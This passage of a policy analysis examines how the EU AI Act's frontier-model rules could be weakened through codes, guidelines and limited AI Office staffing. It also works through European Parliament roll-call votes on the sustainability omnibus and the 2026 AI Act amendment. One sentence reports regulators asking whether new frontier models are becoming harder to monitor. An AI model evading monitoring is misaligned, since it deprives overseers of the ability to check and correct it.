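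Harmonised standards could eventually replace the code. A lenient standard would do more damage than a lenient code, because following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. But standards take years to produce. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. At that pace, a request made today for standards on general-purpose models would produce the first one in 2030.

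Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on interpreting the Act, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The 10²³ figure appears nowhere in the Act. The guidelines also explain how a developer above the 10²⁵ line can contest its status. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the developer has to rely on the model's capabilities. In a later version, the Commission could accept weaker evidence, for example by taking a company's own test results at face value. More models would then escape the heavier duties without any change to the threshold or Article 55. The guidelines do not bind the EU's court, but someone would have to bring a case, and a developer that has just won an exemption has no reason to sue.

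The Act's review clause doesn't change the law by itself, but it creates a scheduled occasion to propose changes. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and resources, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029. The Commission can attach a proposal to amend the Act, which needs the same majorities as any other law. Companies and campaigners know these dates in advance, and an institution that wants to reopen the frontier duties at those times won't have to explain its timing.

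The best evidence on how much these quieter routes matter in practice comes from Pollex and Lenschow's study of two EU environmental policies, the ecolabel and ecodesign. The ecolabel is a voluntary mark for products that do less harm to the environment. Ecodesign sets minimum requirements, such as limits on energy use, that products must meet to be sold in the EU. In both, the basic law leaves the Commission to write the requirements for each type of product. After the financial crisis the Commission gave priority to economic growth, and Pollex and Lenschow found that it used these detailed measures to ease the pressure on producers while the laws themselves barely changed. They call the result "policy dismantling in disguise".

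The frontier rules are in a very similar position. Article 55 is short and general, the code supplies the detail, and the present Commission also gives priority to growth and competitiveness. The frontier rules may be more exposed, because committees of member-state officials vote on ecodesign measures but not on the code. But the code gets more scrutiny, since its signatories are a handful of well-known companies and researchers read it closely, while ecodesign covers dozens of product types that few people follow. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that a law staying the same is weak evidence that the detailed rules under it have too.

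### Weakening by doing little

In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had not yet filled the posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the safety unit. By June 2026 it had only a little over 140 staff. Just over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which cites a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology.

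The safety unit's 40 staff deal with few companies, but those companies employ thousands of people and release new models every few months. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is four times the size of the unit, although some staff elsewhere in the office also work on model supervision. The omnibus lets the office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but that clause does not cover the chapter on general-purpose models.

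Virkkunen was answering a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists. After news about Anthropic's Mythos model, he asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. His group belongs to the right-wing majority that people usually expect to cut regulation. One question doesn't establish a voting pattern, but it suggests that concern about weak enforcement isn't limited to the groups that usually support regulation.

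The Commission has begun enforcement by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to go further if necessary, by evaluating models, imposing fines or removing models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and that the EU needs the means to check.

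The fining power began less than four months ago, so it is too early to call enforcement slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. A more useful test is whether the AI Office moves from asking questions to running its own evaluations during 2027, and whether its staff grows along with the number of models it supervises.

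The effect of an outdated computing threshold is harder to judge than that of a small staff, because the threshold can become stricter or looser over time. Developers keep using more computing, so a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers more models each year, including some that are no longer near the frontier. But better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, so some fall below the threshold. Leaving it unchanged weakens the rules only if those are the models the rules most need to cover.

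### Does needing more consent protect the rules?

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) offers a theory for comparing routes like these. A veto player is any person or body whose consent a change requires. Tsebelis mainly predicts that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. Extra players make no difference, though, if their views lie between those of the others, because they will accept any change that the two extremes accept.

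Suppose, for example, that the strictness of the frontier rules is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and the current law is at 6. The Commission prefers 4, the decisive government in the Council 5, and the Parliament 7. Each accepts a change only if it brings the law closer to its own preference. The Parliament refuses anything below 6 and the other two refuse anything above it, so the law doesn't change.

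Now suppose the Parliament's majority changes and the new majority also prefers 4. All three institutions now prefer any figure between 4 and 6 to the current 6, and they settle on 4.5. A few years later, a serious accident moves the Parliament's preference back to 7, but the Commission still prefers 4 and won't propose anything stricter than 4.5. Even if the accident also changed the Commission's mind, the Council, which prefers 5, would accept nothing above 5.5, so the same vetoes that once protected the stricter rule would prevent a return to it.

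The omnibus is a partial test of the theory. All three institutions had to agree, yet they took only about seven months from proposal to adoption, so the number of veto players was a poor guide to how quickly the law could change. The distance between their positions explains more. All three wanted a postponement, not least because the high-risk rules would otherwise have taken effect on 2 August with the standards unfinished. Where they disagreed, as over abolishing the registration duty, the law stayed closer to the original. New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act also fits this explanation. Two chambers and a governor had to agree, but Democrats controlled all three, and the change took about three months.

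Gravey and Jordan found that many EU environmental policies survived attempts to cut them. This is consistent with the theory but not conclusive, because some of those attempts were never serious.

The theory also predicts that people who want change will favour routes that need consent from fewer parties, and the ecolabel and ecodesign cases fit that prediction. Frontier AI has no equivalent case yet, since the threshold has not moved and the code is still in its first version. If the rules are weakened, the theory predicts that this is more likely to happen through a revised code or lenient guidelines, which need only the Commission's consent, than through an amendment to Article 55.

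Package deals complicate the prediction about repair, because a government that wants a duty restored can get it by giving way on something else. Belgium made a similar trade when it accepted a postponement it partly disliked in exchange for a ban it wanted. Repair may therefore be easier in a wide-ranging omnibus than in a bill of its own, but the omnibus will probably loosen other rules.

The Parliament can change position faster than the Council or the Commission because the European People's Party can vote with the centre one day and the right the next. Governments in the Council change one national election at a time, and a Commission normally serves five years.

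## Counting a majority from European Parliament voting records

The European People's Party sometimes tries both of its possible majorities on the same law within a few weeks. News reports usually name the winning side, but readers can work out from voting records whose votes the winners needed. The first sustainability omnibus is a good example because the People's Party changed partners on it in the autumn of 2025 and the Parliament recorded most of the votes that mattered.

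The omnibus cut back two EU directives, which are laws that member states have to write into national law. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive makes companies publish information about their effects on people and the environment. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive makes large companies look for harm in their supply chains, such as pollution or labour abuses, and act on what they find. The Commission proposed these cuts in February 2025. That April, the Parliament held an urgent vote to postpone some of the duties, and it then had to decide which companies would still have them.

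### Reading a roll call

For each day of voting, the European Parliament publishes a file that lists members' names under a plus (in favour), a minus (against) or a zero (abstention). The free website HowTheyVote.eu sorts the same votes by political group and country, so few people work from that file. According to its *About* page, the site collects roll calls from 2019 onwards and records every member as for, against, abstaining or not voting.

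"Did not vote" covers members who were ill, travelling or staying away to avoid choosing, and the data don't show which. At first reading, abstaining and staying away have the same effect on the result, so members who want to stop a text have to vote against it.

Members who press the wrong button can file a correction. The Parliament prints corrections beside the vote, but they never change the result, and HowTheyVote.eu leaves them out. The omission seldom matters, but in March 2026 a paragraph on EU enlargement passed by 301 votes to 300, according to *Plenary Voting Analysis* by EUmatrix, a firm that tracks EU votes. When a vote is that close, it is worth checking the Parliament's own file before naming the decisive member.

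A group's line is the position that most of its voting members took. Members who voted otherwise are defectors, and they are common because the groups have no strict discipline. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026), a think tank, studied 221 roll calls from the first year of the present Parliament. It found that the Socialists and Democrats were the most cohesive group, while the Conservatives and Reformists and the Patriots varied most. The People's Party voted together on most subjects and was least united on the environment. Still, its members hardly split over the sustainability omnibus.

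### The committee deal and its defeat

The Parliament's legal affairs committee began with a centrist compromise. The rapporteur, Jörgen Warborn of the People's Party, had some leverage because he had warned that he would turn to far-right groups if the centre and left rejected his proposal, according to the European Outdoor Group (2025), a trade association. The committee approved the text on 13 October. It raised the threshold for sustainability reporting to at least 1,000 employees, according to Proskauer's *European Parliament rejects Omnibus negotiating mandate on CSRD and CSDDD simplification* (2025). The threshold in the law then in force was 250 employees.

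The committee wanted to take this text into talks with the Council without further scrutiny by the full Parliament. BDO's *EU Parliament rejects JURI proposal on sustainability reporting and due diligence laws* (2025) reports that members refused to allow this on 22 October, by 318 votes to 309 with 34 abstentions. Under the Parliament's rules, the text then had to go to the full Parliament on 13 November, where members could table new amendments.

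The October ballot was secret, so nobody can look up who defected, but we can estimate a minimum from the vote totals. The People's Party, the Socialists and Renew had 399 seats between them, and 362 of their members took part in the November vote three weeks later. If the same number took part in October, at least 53 of them voted against the compromise or abstained, since only 309 members of the whole Parliament supported it. The true figure was probably higher, because more members voted in October (661) than in November (644), and some of the 309 may have come from other groups.

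Warborn blamed Socialists who ignored their group's position. Renew's Pascal Canfin also criticised pro-European members for rejecting the compromise, which he called "playing with fire", according to Brussels Signal's *'EPP joins new right-wing majority' in European Parliament, say Patriots*. Both may be right about the Socialists, but members of Warborn's own group who wanted deeper cuts also had a reason to vote no, and the secret ballot hides their votes too. Linklaters' *EU* note on the vote takes the safer view that the cause of the defeat is unclear.

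### Whose votes counted on 13 November

The People's Party and its centrist partners kept negotiating for a few days. On the eve of the vote, Agence Europe's *European Parliament prepares for EPP and far-right groups to vote together* reported that the talks had failed. The text that passed the next day went further than the committee's. It raised the reporting threshold to 1,750 employees and €450 million in turnover, limited due diligence to companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and dropped the duty to prepare climate transition plans, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Omnibus I* (2025).

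The Parliament adopted it by 382 votes to 249, with 13 abstentions. These are the group figures from HowTheyVote.eu's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 172 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Patriots for Europe | 76 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 71 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
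| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 23 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Renew Europe | 17 | 46 | 1 | 11 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 15 | 109 | 0 | 12 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0 | 47 | 0 | 6 |
| The Left | 0 | 40 | 0 | 6 |
| Non-attached members | 8 | 6 | 11 | 5 |

Four groups voted for the text, with only one vote against among them, from a member of the People's Party. The Greens and The Left voted unanimously against it. Only Renew and the Socialists split significantly. About a quarter of Renew members who voted supported the text, as did about an eighth of the Socialists. Country figures help to explain these defections. France's members divided 38 to 38, but Poland's voted 45 to 4 in favour and Romania's 26 to 1. Romania's result suggests that Romanian Socialists cast a good part of the fifteen Socialist votes in favour.

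A majority of 133 looks as if it had votes to spare, and the way to check is to take supporters away. Keep only the People's Party, the Patriots and the Conservatives and Reformists:

172 + 76 + 71 = 319

Then suppose that the other 63 supporters (23 from Sovereign Nations, 17 from Renew, 15 Socialists and 8 non-attached members) had all voted against:

249 + 63 = 312

The text still passes, by 319 to 312. Mary Khan of Sovereign Nations celebrated the result as a victory for a majority on the right, but the People's Party did not need any votes from her group, the Socialists or the liberals that day.

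The People's Party needed both of the other groups on its right, at least if they had been willing to vote with the left against the text. If the Patriots had switched sides, the text would have failed by 306 to 325. If the Conservatives and Reformists had switched instead, it would have failed by 311 to 320. To defeat the text by abstaining, both groups would have had to do so. If only the 76 Patriots had abstained, it would have passed by 306 to 249.

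The 319 to 312 result is weak because it depends on who turned up. Going by the group lines, 74 members missed the vote. If all of them had attended and voted with the side to which this test assigns their group, the three groups would have lost by 349 to 356. They could therefore pass the text on the day but could not count on doing so in a full chamber. The votes of Sovereign Nations and the defectors protected them against that risk, which would matter to a party leader deciding whether to hold a vote.

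The test also treats the other members' choices as fixed, though the People's Party could have gone back to the Socialists if the Patriots had asked for too much. "Needed" here means needed for this text, which the centre had declined to support.

### What changed by December

Talks with the Council began on 18 November, and the Parliament approved the outcome on 16 December by 428 votes to 218, with 17 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements* summarises the final text. Reporting applies to companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. From July 2029, due diligence applies to those with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Negotiators kept the November threshold for due diligence and returned to the committee's 1,000 employees for reporting.

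The yes side gained 46 votes, 39 of them from Renew, whose support rose from 17 to 56. The People's Party gained three, the Conservatives and Reformists two, the non-attached members two and the Patriots one. Sovereign Nations stayed at 23 and the Socialists lost one. Renew's shift made a right-wing majority look, on a chart, like a broad coalition from the liberals to the far right.

Did the People's Party then depend less on the groups to its right? Running the same tests on both votes gives a mixed answer.

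| If these supporters had voted against | 13 November | 16 December |
|---|---|---|
| None (the real result) | 382 to 249 | 428 to 218 |
| Sovereign Nations | 359 to 272 | 405 to 241 |
| Everyone except the People's Party, Patriots, and Conservatives and Reformists | 319 to 312 | 325 to 321 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 311 to 320, fails | 355 to 291 |
| Patriots | 306 to 325, fails | 351 to 295 |
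| Patriots and Conservatives and Reformists | 235 to 396, fails | 278 to 368, fails |

In December the law would still have passed if either the Patriots or the Conservatives and Reformists had changed sides. In November either group could have defeated it by doing so. Renew's votes gave the People's Party some protection against losing one partner, but could not replace both because the Socialists stayed out. The three groups that had enough votes in November had enough again in December, by four votes.

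Renew's support for the final text in December does not necessarily mean it changed its mind about the policy. That text was milder on reporting than the November one, which would be a good reason to support it, but the December vote was also on a finished package. Governments mattered as well. According to an AFP report on TerraDaily, Emmanuel Macron, whose party belongs to Renew, and Friedrich Merz, whose party belongs to the People's Party, were among the leaders who first called for scrapping the due diligence law. The November vote is a better guide to what Renew's members wanted than the December vote, which shows what they would accept.

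The Socialists' behaviour in December shows the danger of relying on one roll call. The Greens and The Left backed a motion to reject the deal outright, which failed by 117 to 540, with 111 Socialists voting against it, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*. Then 112 Socialists voted against adopting the same deal. A reader who saw only one of these votes would take them for supporters of the omnibus or for allies of the Greens, depending on which vote it was. Most likely, they wanted some kind of simplification law but not this one, and knew the deal would pass without them.

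### From votes to seats

A past vote shows the turnout on one day, but judging a future vote requires the number of seats each group holds. A reader can calculate this from a HowTheyVote.eu page by adding the group's members who voted to those who did not. The table applies this method to the June 2026 vote on the AI Act, recorded in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

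| Group | Voted | Did not vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 168 | 16 | 184 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129 | 7 | 136 |
| Patriots for Europe | 77 | 8 | 85 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 75 | 6 | 81 |
| Renew Europe | 68 | 9 | 77 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 46 | 7 | 53 |
| The Left | 41 | 4 | 45 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Non-attached members | 28 | 2 | 30 |

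The total is 718, which leaves two of the 720 seats unaccounted for. These are the combinations worth comparing with 361, the number needed at second reading and for objections to delegated acts:

| Combination | Seats | Compared with 361 |
|---|---|---|
| People's Party, Socialists, Renew and Greens | 450 | 89 above |
| People's Party, Socialists and Renew | 397 | 36 above |
| People's Party, Conservatives and Reformists, Patriots and Sovereign Nations | 377 | 16 above |
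| The same without Sovereign Nations | 350 | 11 below |
| Socialists, Renew, Greens and The Left | 311 | 50 below |

The bottom row shows why the People's Party is pivotal. The groups to its left cannot reach 361 votes without it, even with all 30 non-attached members on their side. Before the 2024 election, left and liberal groups sometimes outvoted the People's Party. They can now do so only if some of its members, or groups to its right, vote with them or stay away.

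The fourth row helps show how much Sovereign Nations, the furthest-right group, matters. At first reading, the People's Party can win without it if attendance is favourable, as in November. Where the treaty requires 361 votes, the People's Party needs Sovereign Nations to win with the right alone.

Even 377 seats may not produce 361 votes, because about one member in eleven is usually absent. The four groups cast 342 votes in favour on 13 November and 348 on 16 December, so the totals of 382 and 428 passed 361 only with votes from Renew, Socialist and non-attached members. The centre has the same problem to a lesser degree. In June 2026 the People's Party, the Socialists and Renew had 365 members present, so five defections would have left them short of 361. The Parliament approved the present Commission in November 2024 with 370 votes, and *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a study from the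 Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (Sieps), records the same number for the Parliament's April 2026 position on the EU's long-term budget.

A right-wing majority that wanted to narrow the frontier duties in Article 55 of the AI Act could plausibly pass its version at first reading, but it would struggle to impose that version on a Council that disagreed. A centrist majority that wanted to stop the Commission from raising the computing threshold would need almost perfect attendance and discipline to reach 361 votes.

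Seat counts also go out of date. Between November 2025 and June 2026 the People's Party fell from 188 seats to 184. Two of the losses were Dutch members who moved to the Conservatives and Reformists in March 2026 over climate policy and the trade deal with South America's Mercosur countries. Their move left the right-wing total unchanged but took two seats from the centre, so it's worth recounting with the latest vote.

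### How often the People's Party turns right

It takes more than one omnibus to show which parties regularly vote together. EUmatrix has tracked every roll call since the 2024 election and compared how the People's Party, the Socialists and the Patriots voted. By March 2026, the People's Party and the Socialists had beaten the Patriots in 56.6 per cent of votes, the People's Party and the Patriots had beaten the Socialists in 14.7 per cent, and all three had agreed in 23.6 per cent. The People's Party was on the winning side in 94 per cent of votes, the Socialists in 85.2 per cent and the Patriots in 38.3 per cent.

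CEPS's *The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (2026) reports that the centrist majority still holds in around 85 per cent of plenary votes, including all those on the budget. But it argues that the Parliament now resembles a national parliament with a minority government, in which the European People's Party (EPP) chooses partners file by file. CEPS lists laws on which the party chose the right, including the sustainability omnibus, the delay and reduction of the EU's deforestation rules, and changes to migration law. It adds that the party can still lose, as it did in January 2026, when the far left, the Greens, the far right and some centrist rebels outvoted it and referred the Mercosur deal to the EU's court.

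Both descriptions are accurate, because a vote on a budget line counts the same as a vote on a law. Nicolai von Ondarza, a political scientist who publishes monthly counts, looked at final votes only. The Good Lobby (2026) reports from his figures that seven of the Parliament's 35 final votes in June 2026 needed a far-right group's support to pass. That is one in five, compared with about one in seven on EUmatrix's broader measure. The seven included votes on tobacco taxation and wastewater rules as well as migration. One month is a small sample, and June included unusually contested files.

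The Good Lobby, a campaign group that opposes cooperation between the People's Party and the far right, runs its own tracker. Its entry *The new right far right EU majority goes public* (2026) lists 19 occasions between 2024 and March 2026 on which the two voted together. The list is useful for finding cases but is a poor measure of frequency, because it combines committee and plenary votes and leaves out the occasions when the People's Party voted with the centre.

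Stratulat and Kovács (2025) come close to contradicting all this. In *The European Parliament's cordon sanitaire*, published a week after the November vote, they argue that the exclusion of the far right has "rarely been stronger". The cordon sanitaire is the mainstream groups' informal practice of refusing to cooperate with the far right, for example by denying it committee chairs. Stratulat and Kovács tested it by checking who signs amendments together. In the previous Parliament, 64 per cent of Conservatives and Reformists had signed at least one amendment with the mainstream, as had 42 per cent of members of Identity and Democracy, the main far-right group at the time. The figures are now 24 per cent for the Conservatives and Reformists and zero for the Patriots and Sovereign Nations. They also found that the People's Party agreed with the Conservatives and Reformists in 53 per cent of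 sessions, down from 62 per cent.

Their co-signing data are a poor guide to majorities like November's, because the People's Party can table its own amendments and let the right vote for them without any joint signature. The second finding is more convincing. Stratulat and Kovács attribute the Parliament's drift to the right less to new alliances than to the disappearance of the left-liberal coalitions that used to pass parts of the EU's climate programme, and the seat table supports this. For frontier AI, it implies that the Parliament could pass a weaker rule without the left but could not restore a stronger one without the People's Party.

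All these counts probably understate the right's influence. EUmatrix's *Coalition and legislative trends in the new, fragmented EP* (2025), an analysis of the first 1,200 roll calls, found that the People's Party used the option of a right-wing majority mainly as leverage over the centre-left and turned to it when talks failed. Warborn's warning before the October vote fits this pattern. If the Socialists had given in and supported his compromise, every database would have recorded a centrist majority, even though the threat would have shaped the text.

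Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026) reported on 25 November that the EPP's two partners had left the talks after it again sided with the far right. This does the EPP little harm on files where it can win without them, but more on the budget, where it has always relied on the centre. So far the suspension has not stopped the EPP from siding with the far right. A longer break would make right-wing majorities more likely on the next omnibus, since the centre would not be offering the EPP a deal.

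### Where the records mislead

The biggest gap is that the Parliament doesn't record how each member voted in many of its votes. Since 2009, every final vote on a law has had to be a roll call, but that rule doesn't cover most other votes. *Political Splits and Compromise in the European Parliament*, an older Robert Schuman Foundation study, put the recorded share at about a third. The most informative vote on the sustainability omnibus, the October defeat, is missing from HowTheyVote.eu because it was secret. Committee votes are on the committees' own pages.

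Thierse (2016) found in *Inside the voting behaviour of MEPs* that political groups often request a roll call to advertise their own position. The Jacques Delors Institute's literature review reports Finke's finding that small groups such as the Greens used recorded votes to show loyalty to voters at home, while larger parties put off recorded votes until the final decision. A group that wanted to quietly weaken a duty on frontier AI developers would therefore prefer a show of hands, and opponents who wanted to embarrass it would request a roll call.

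*Off the Record*, a study of a full year of European Parliament votes, shows that the resulting bias can be serious. It argues that recorded votes are not a random sample, and that the reasons for requesting them are linked to the behaviour researchers use them to measure. A group that looks united in the roll calls may have been divided in the votes it chose not to record, or the other way round. The 2009 rule let researchers check for this bias. According to the same Jacques Delors Institute review, Yordanova and Mühlböck compared compulsory roll calls with requested ones and found that earlier studies had underestimated how united the groups were, because requested votes tended to be the contentious ones.

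Final votes are fully recorded, but they often take place after the main disagreements have been settled. In March 2026 the Parliament voted 458 to 103 to extend a temporary law that allows online services to scan for child sexual abuse material. EUmatrix's account of the amendments shows much more division. One amendment, which limited scanning to people whom a judicial authority had flagged on reasonable suspicion, passed by 235 to 203 with 174 abstentions. The Conservatives and Reformists, the Greens and The Left voted for it, the People's Party voted against, and the Socialists, Renew and the Patriots split. On another amendment, to forbid any weakening of encryption, the Patriots and the Conservatives and Reformists sided with the Greens and lost. These two results are evidence against counting the groups to the right of the People's Party as automatic votes for lighter digital rules.

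An amendment can also pass and cause the whole text to fail. In 2024 the People's Party and the groups to its right added strict migration language to a resolution on the 2025 budget. The Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left then voted against the whole resolution, and it failed.

Of the 221 roll calls in the Jacques Delors Institute study, ten concerned technology and digital policy, 57 the budget and 40 foreign affairs, so a percentage based on all of them is very weak evidence of how groups vote on regulation. One text can also distort a count. In the March 2026 session, 154 roll calls, more than half the total, were on a single non-binding resolution about housing. EUmatrix's figure for how often the People's Party and Patriots beat the Socialists fell from 15.4 to 14.7 per cent after that session, probably in large part because of the housing votes.

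The results also depend on how researchers treat members who are absent or change group. The Jacques Delors Institute scores a vote in favour as plus one, a vote against as minus one, and both abstention and absence as zero, so a group that deliberately abstains as a bloc looks the same as one whose members were absent. *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament* (2025) leaves out members who took part in fewer than half of the roll calls, and assigns those who changed group to the one where they spent most of the term. That is sensible for mapping a whole Parliament, but it would hide the two Dutch members who left the People's Party, and such members matter most when a vote is decided by four or seven votes.

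Looking only for right-wing majorities can miss cases where the centre supports weakening a law. In the same March session, the Parliament passed new rules on emission credits for lorry makers by 473 to 81. The Socialists voted with the People's Party, Renew and all three groups on the right, while the Greens and The Left objected that the rules were too lenient. Similarly, the sustainability package's simplification of the EU's carbon border charge won broad support in September 2025, as Agence Europe's *The hard Right is softening the European Green Deal* recalls, two months before the fight over company reporting. Checking whether a text weakens anything has to come before counting who voted with whom, because the widest majorities attract the least attention.

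## Reading the votes on the 2026 amendment of the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI passed its final vote in the Parliament by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. That margin overstates agreement, because most of those who abstained belonged to groups that wanted deeper cuts. The People's Party and the three groups to its right had enough members in the chamber that day to pass a deeper cut without other groups. The People's Party voted with the centre instead, and its reasons help in judging whether it would do the same on a bill that changed the frontier duties.

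### From the committees to the final vote

The internal market and civil liberties committees handled the bill jointly. Their rapporteurs were, respectively, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew. The table follows the bill from committee to the last vote.

| Date in 2026 | What members voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
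| 18 March | Parliament's position, in the two committees | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | The same position, in the full Parliament | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June | The deal with the Council, in the two committees | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | The Patriots' motion against approving the deal | 135 | 468 | 51 |
| 16 June | The deal, in the full Parliament | 423 | 57 | 174 |

Between March and June the bill lost 146 supporters in the full Parliament, but only twelve more members voted against it. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) shows that the change came from the right, most of which abstained in June. In March, no member of the Conservatives and Reformists or the Patriots had voted against the text or abstained. The Left cast 25 of the 45 votes against that month, and the rest came from non-attached members, seven Greens and two Socialists.

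The text changed before the June vote. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, the committees wanted lighter AI Act obligations for many products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys. The final deal moved only machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, so members who had voted for the wider relief got less of it. In the European Parliament's statement on the final vote, McNamara called the move "a limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards".

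The wider relief had passed in March with the votes of the People's Party, the Socialists and Renew, and talks with the Council then narrowed it. An analyst who counted only right-wing majorities would have missed that a centrist majority had backed more relief than became law.

### Who carried the deal

These are the group totals for the final vote, from HowTheyVote.eu.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
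|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The People's Party, the Socialists and Renew cast 338 of the votes in favour. If everyone in the other groups had voted against, the deal would still have passed by 338 to 293, so it did not need the Greens' 35 votes. The three groups on the right accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, and The Left cast more than half of the votes against.

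The earlier test of moving one group's supporters to the other side gives odd results here because it treats the right's abstentions as fixed. The deal passes by 309 to 171 if the Socialists who backed it switch sides, and by 256 to 224 if the People's Party's supporters do, which would make the largest group in the Parliament dispensable. But a group can safely abstain when its votes won't change the result, and might vote differently when they would. So the table also gives the results with the 135 right-wing abstainers counted as votes against.

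| If these members had voted against | Abstainers on the right still abstain | Abstainers on the right also vote against |
|---|---|---|
| None (the real votes) | 423 to 57 | 423 to 192 |
| Socialist supporters | 309 to 171 | 309 to 306 |
| Socialist and Renew supporters | 252 to 228 | 252 to 363, fails |
| People's Party supporters | 256 to 224 | 256 to 359, fails |

The right-hand column is the better guide to which groups mattered. The deal could not have passed if the People's Party and the right had both firmly opposed it. It could have passed without the Socialists, but only by three votes and only because most Greens backed it.

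### Opposite reasons for the same abstention

Piotr Müller, who led the Conservatives and Reformists' work on the amendment, announced the day before the vote that his group would abstain because the amendment did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (Pisonero Hernández) reports the same complaint from the Patriots, Sovereign Nations and Renew. The Greens and The Left objected that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and that reopening the AI Act was unnecessary.

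The Greens and The Left made the same criticism, but three-quarters of the Greens who took part supported the deal and three-quarters of The Left opposed it. Both welcomed the nudification ban, so they probably disagreed about whether it justified accepting the rest of the deal. The Greens also had a stake in the deal, because Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who chairs the internal market committee, was one of the two chairs who formally presented it to the full Parliament. Amnesty International and eight other groups had urged members to reject it, arguing that it would make it routine to reopen rights protections through omnibus laws.

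France's members accounted for a third of the abstentions. Of the 73 who voted, 57 abstained, nine voted against and seven voted in favour. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the French members of Renew and the French Socialists largely abstained, while the Patriots refused to support the compromise. Emmanuel Macron's party and Marine Le Pen's therefore both largely abstained.

Renew's official complaint was that the law simplified too little, but the March votes suggest that its French members had a different one. Eleven of them abstained on the Parliament's position as a whole and voted against Amendment 81, a committee proposal put to a separate vote. Most of The Left, twelve Greens and nine Socialists also opposed the amendment, while almost everyone to the right of Renew supported it, and it passed by 548 to 74. The French members probably thought the bill cut too much, at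 least on that point, so it would be a mistake to count them as potential votes for deeper cuts.

### The deeper cut that had the numbers

Under Rule 60(3) of the Parliament's rules, a political group can ask the full Parliament to vote on amendments instead of the negotiated deal. The Patriots did so. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) records that members would vote on three amendments from the Patriots and eleven from the Conservatives and Reformists only if the Patriots' motion passed. Parliament rejected the motion by 468 to 135, so it never voted on the amendments.

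According to Pisonero Hernàndez in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, the two main proposals from the Conservatives and Reformists would have narrowed the Act. One specified that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they reach the market. The other required a "high risk" classification to depend on a genuine safety function.

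Going by attendance at the final vote, a united right could have carried the motion and then the amendments:

People's Party 168 + Patriots 77 + Conservatives and Reformists 75 + Sovereign Nations 22 = 342

Socialists 129 + Renew 68 + Greens 46 + The Left 41 + non-attached 28 = 312

The 30-vote lead is smaller than it looks. If 15 of the 168 People's Party members had switched sides, the vote would have tied at 327 each, and a tied vote fails. If 30 had abstained, it would have tied at 312 each. If the 22 Sovereign Nations members had abstained, the other three groups would have won by only 320 to 312, and if those members had voted against, the other three would have lost by 320 to 334. The People's Party can be disciplined enough to prevent such defections, as it was on the sustainability omnibus. But a deeper cut to AI rules would have needed the votes of the whole party and two or three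 partners.

Even the partners did not all support the motion. The vote on the motion and the final vote each had 654 participants. The Patriots, the Conservatives and Reformists and Sovereign Nations had 174 members present between them, but the motion received 135 votes, so at least 39 of their members did not support it. The number is higher if any of the 135 votes came from outside these groups.

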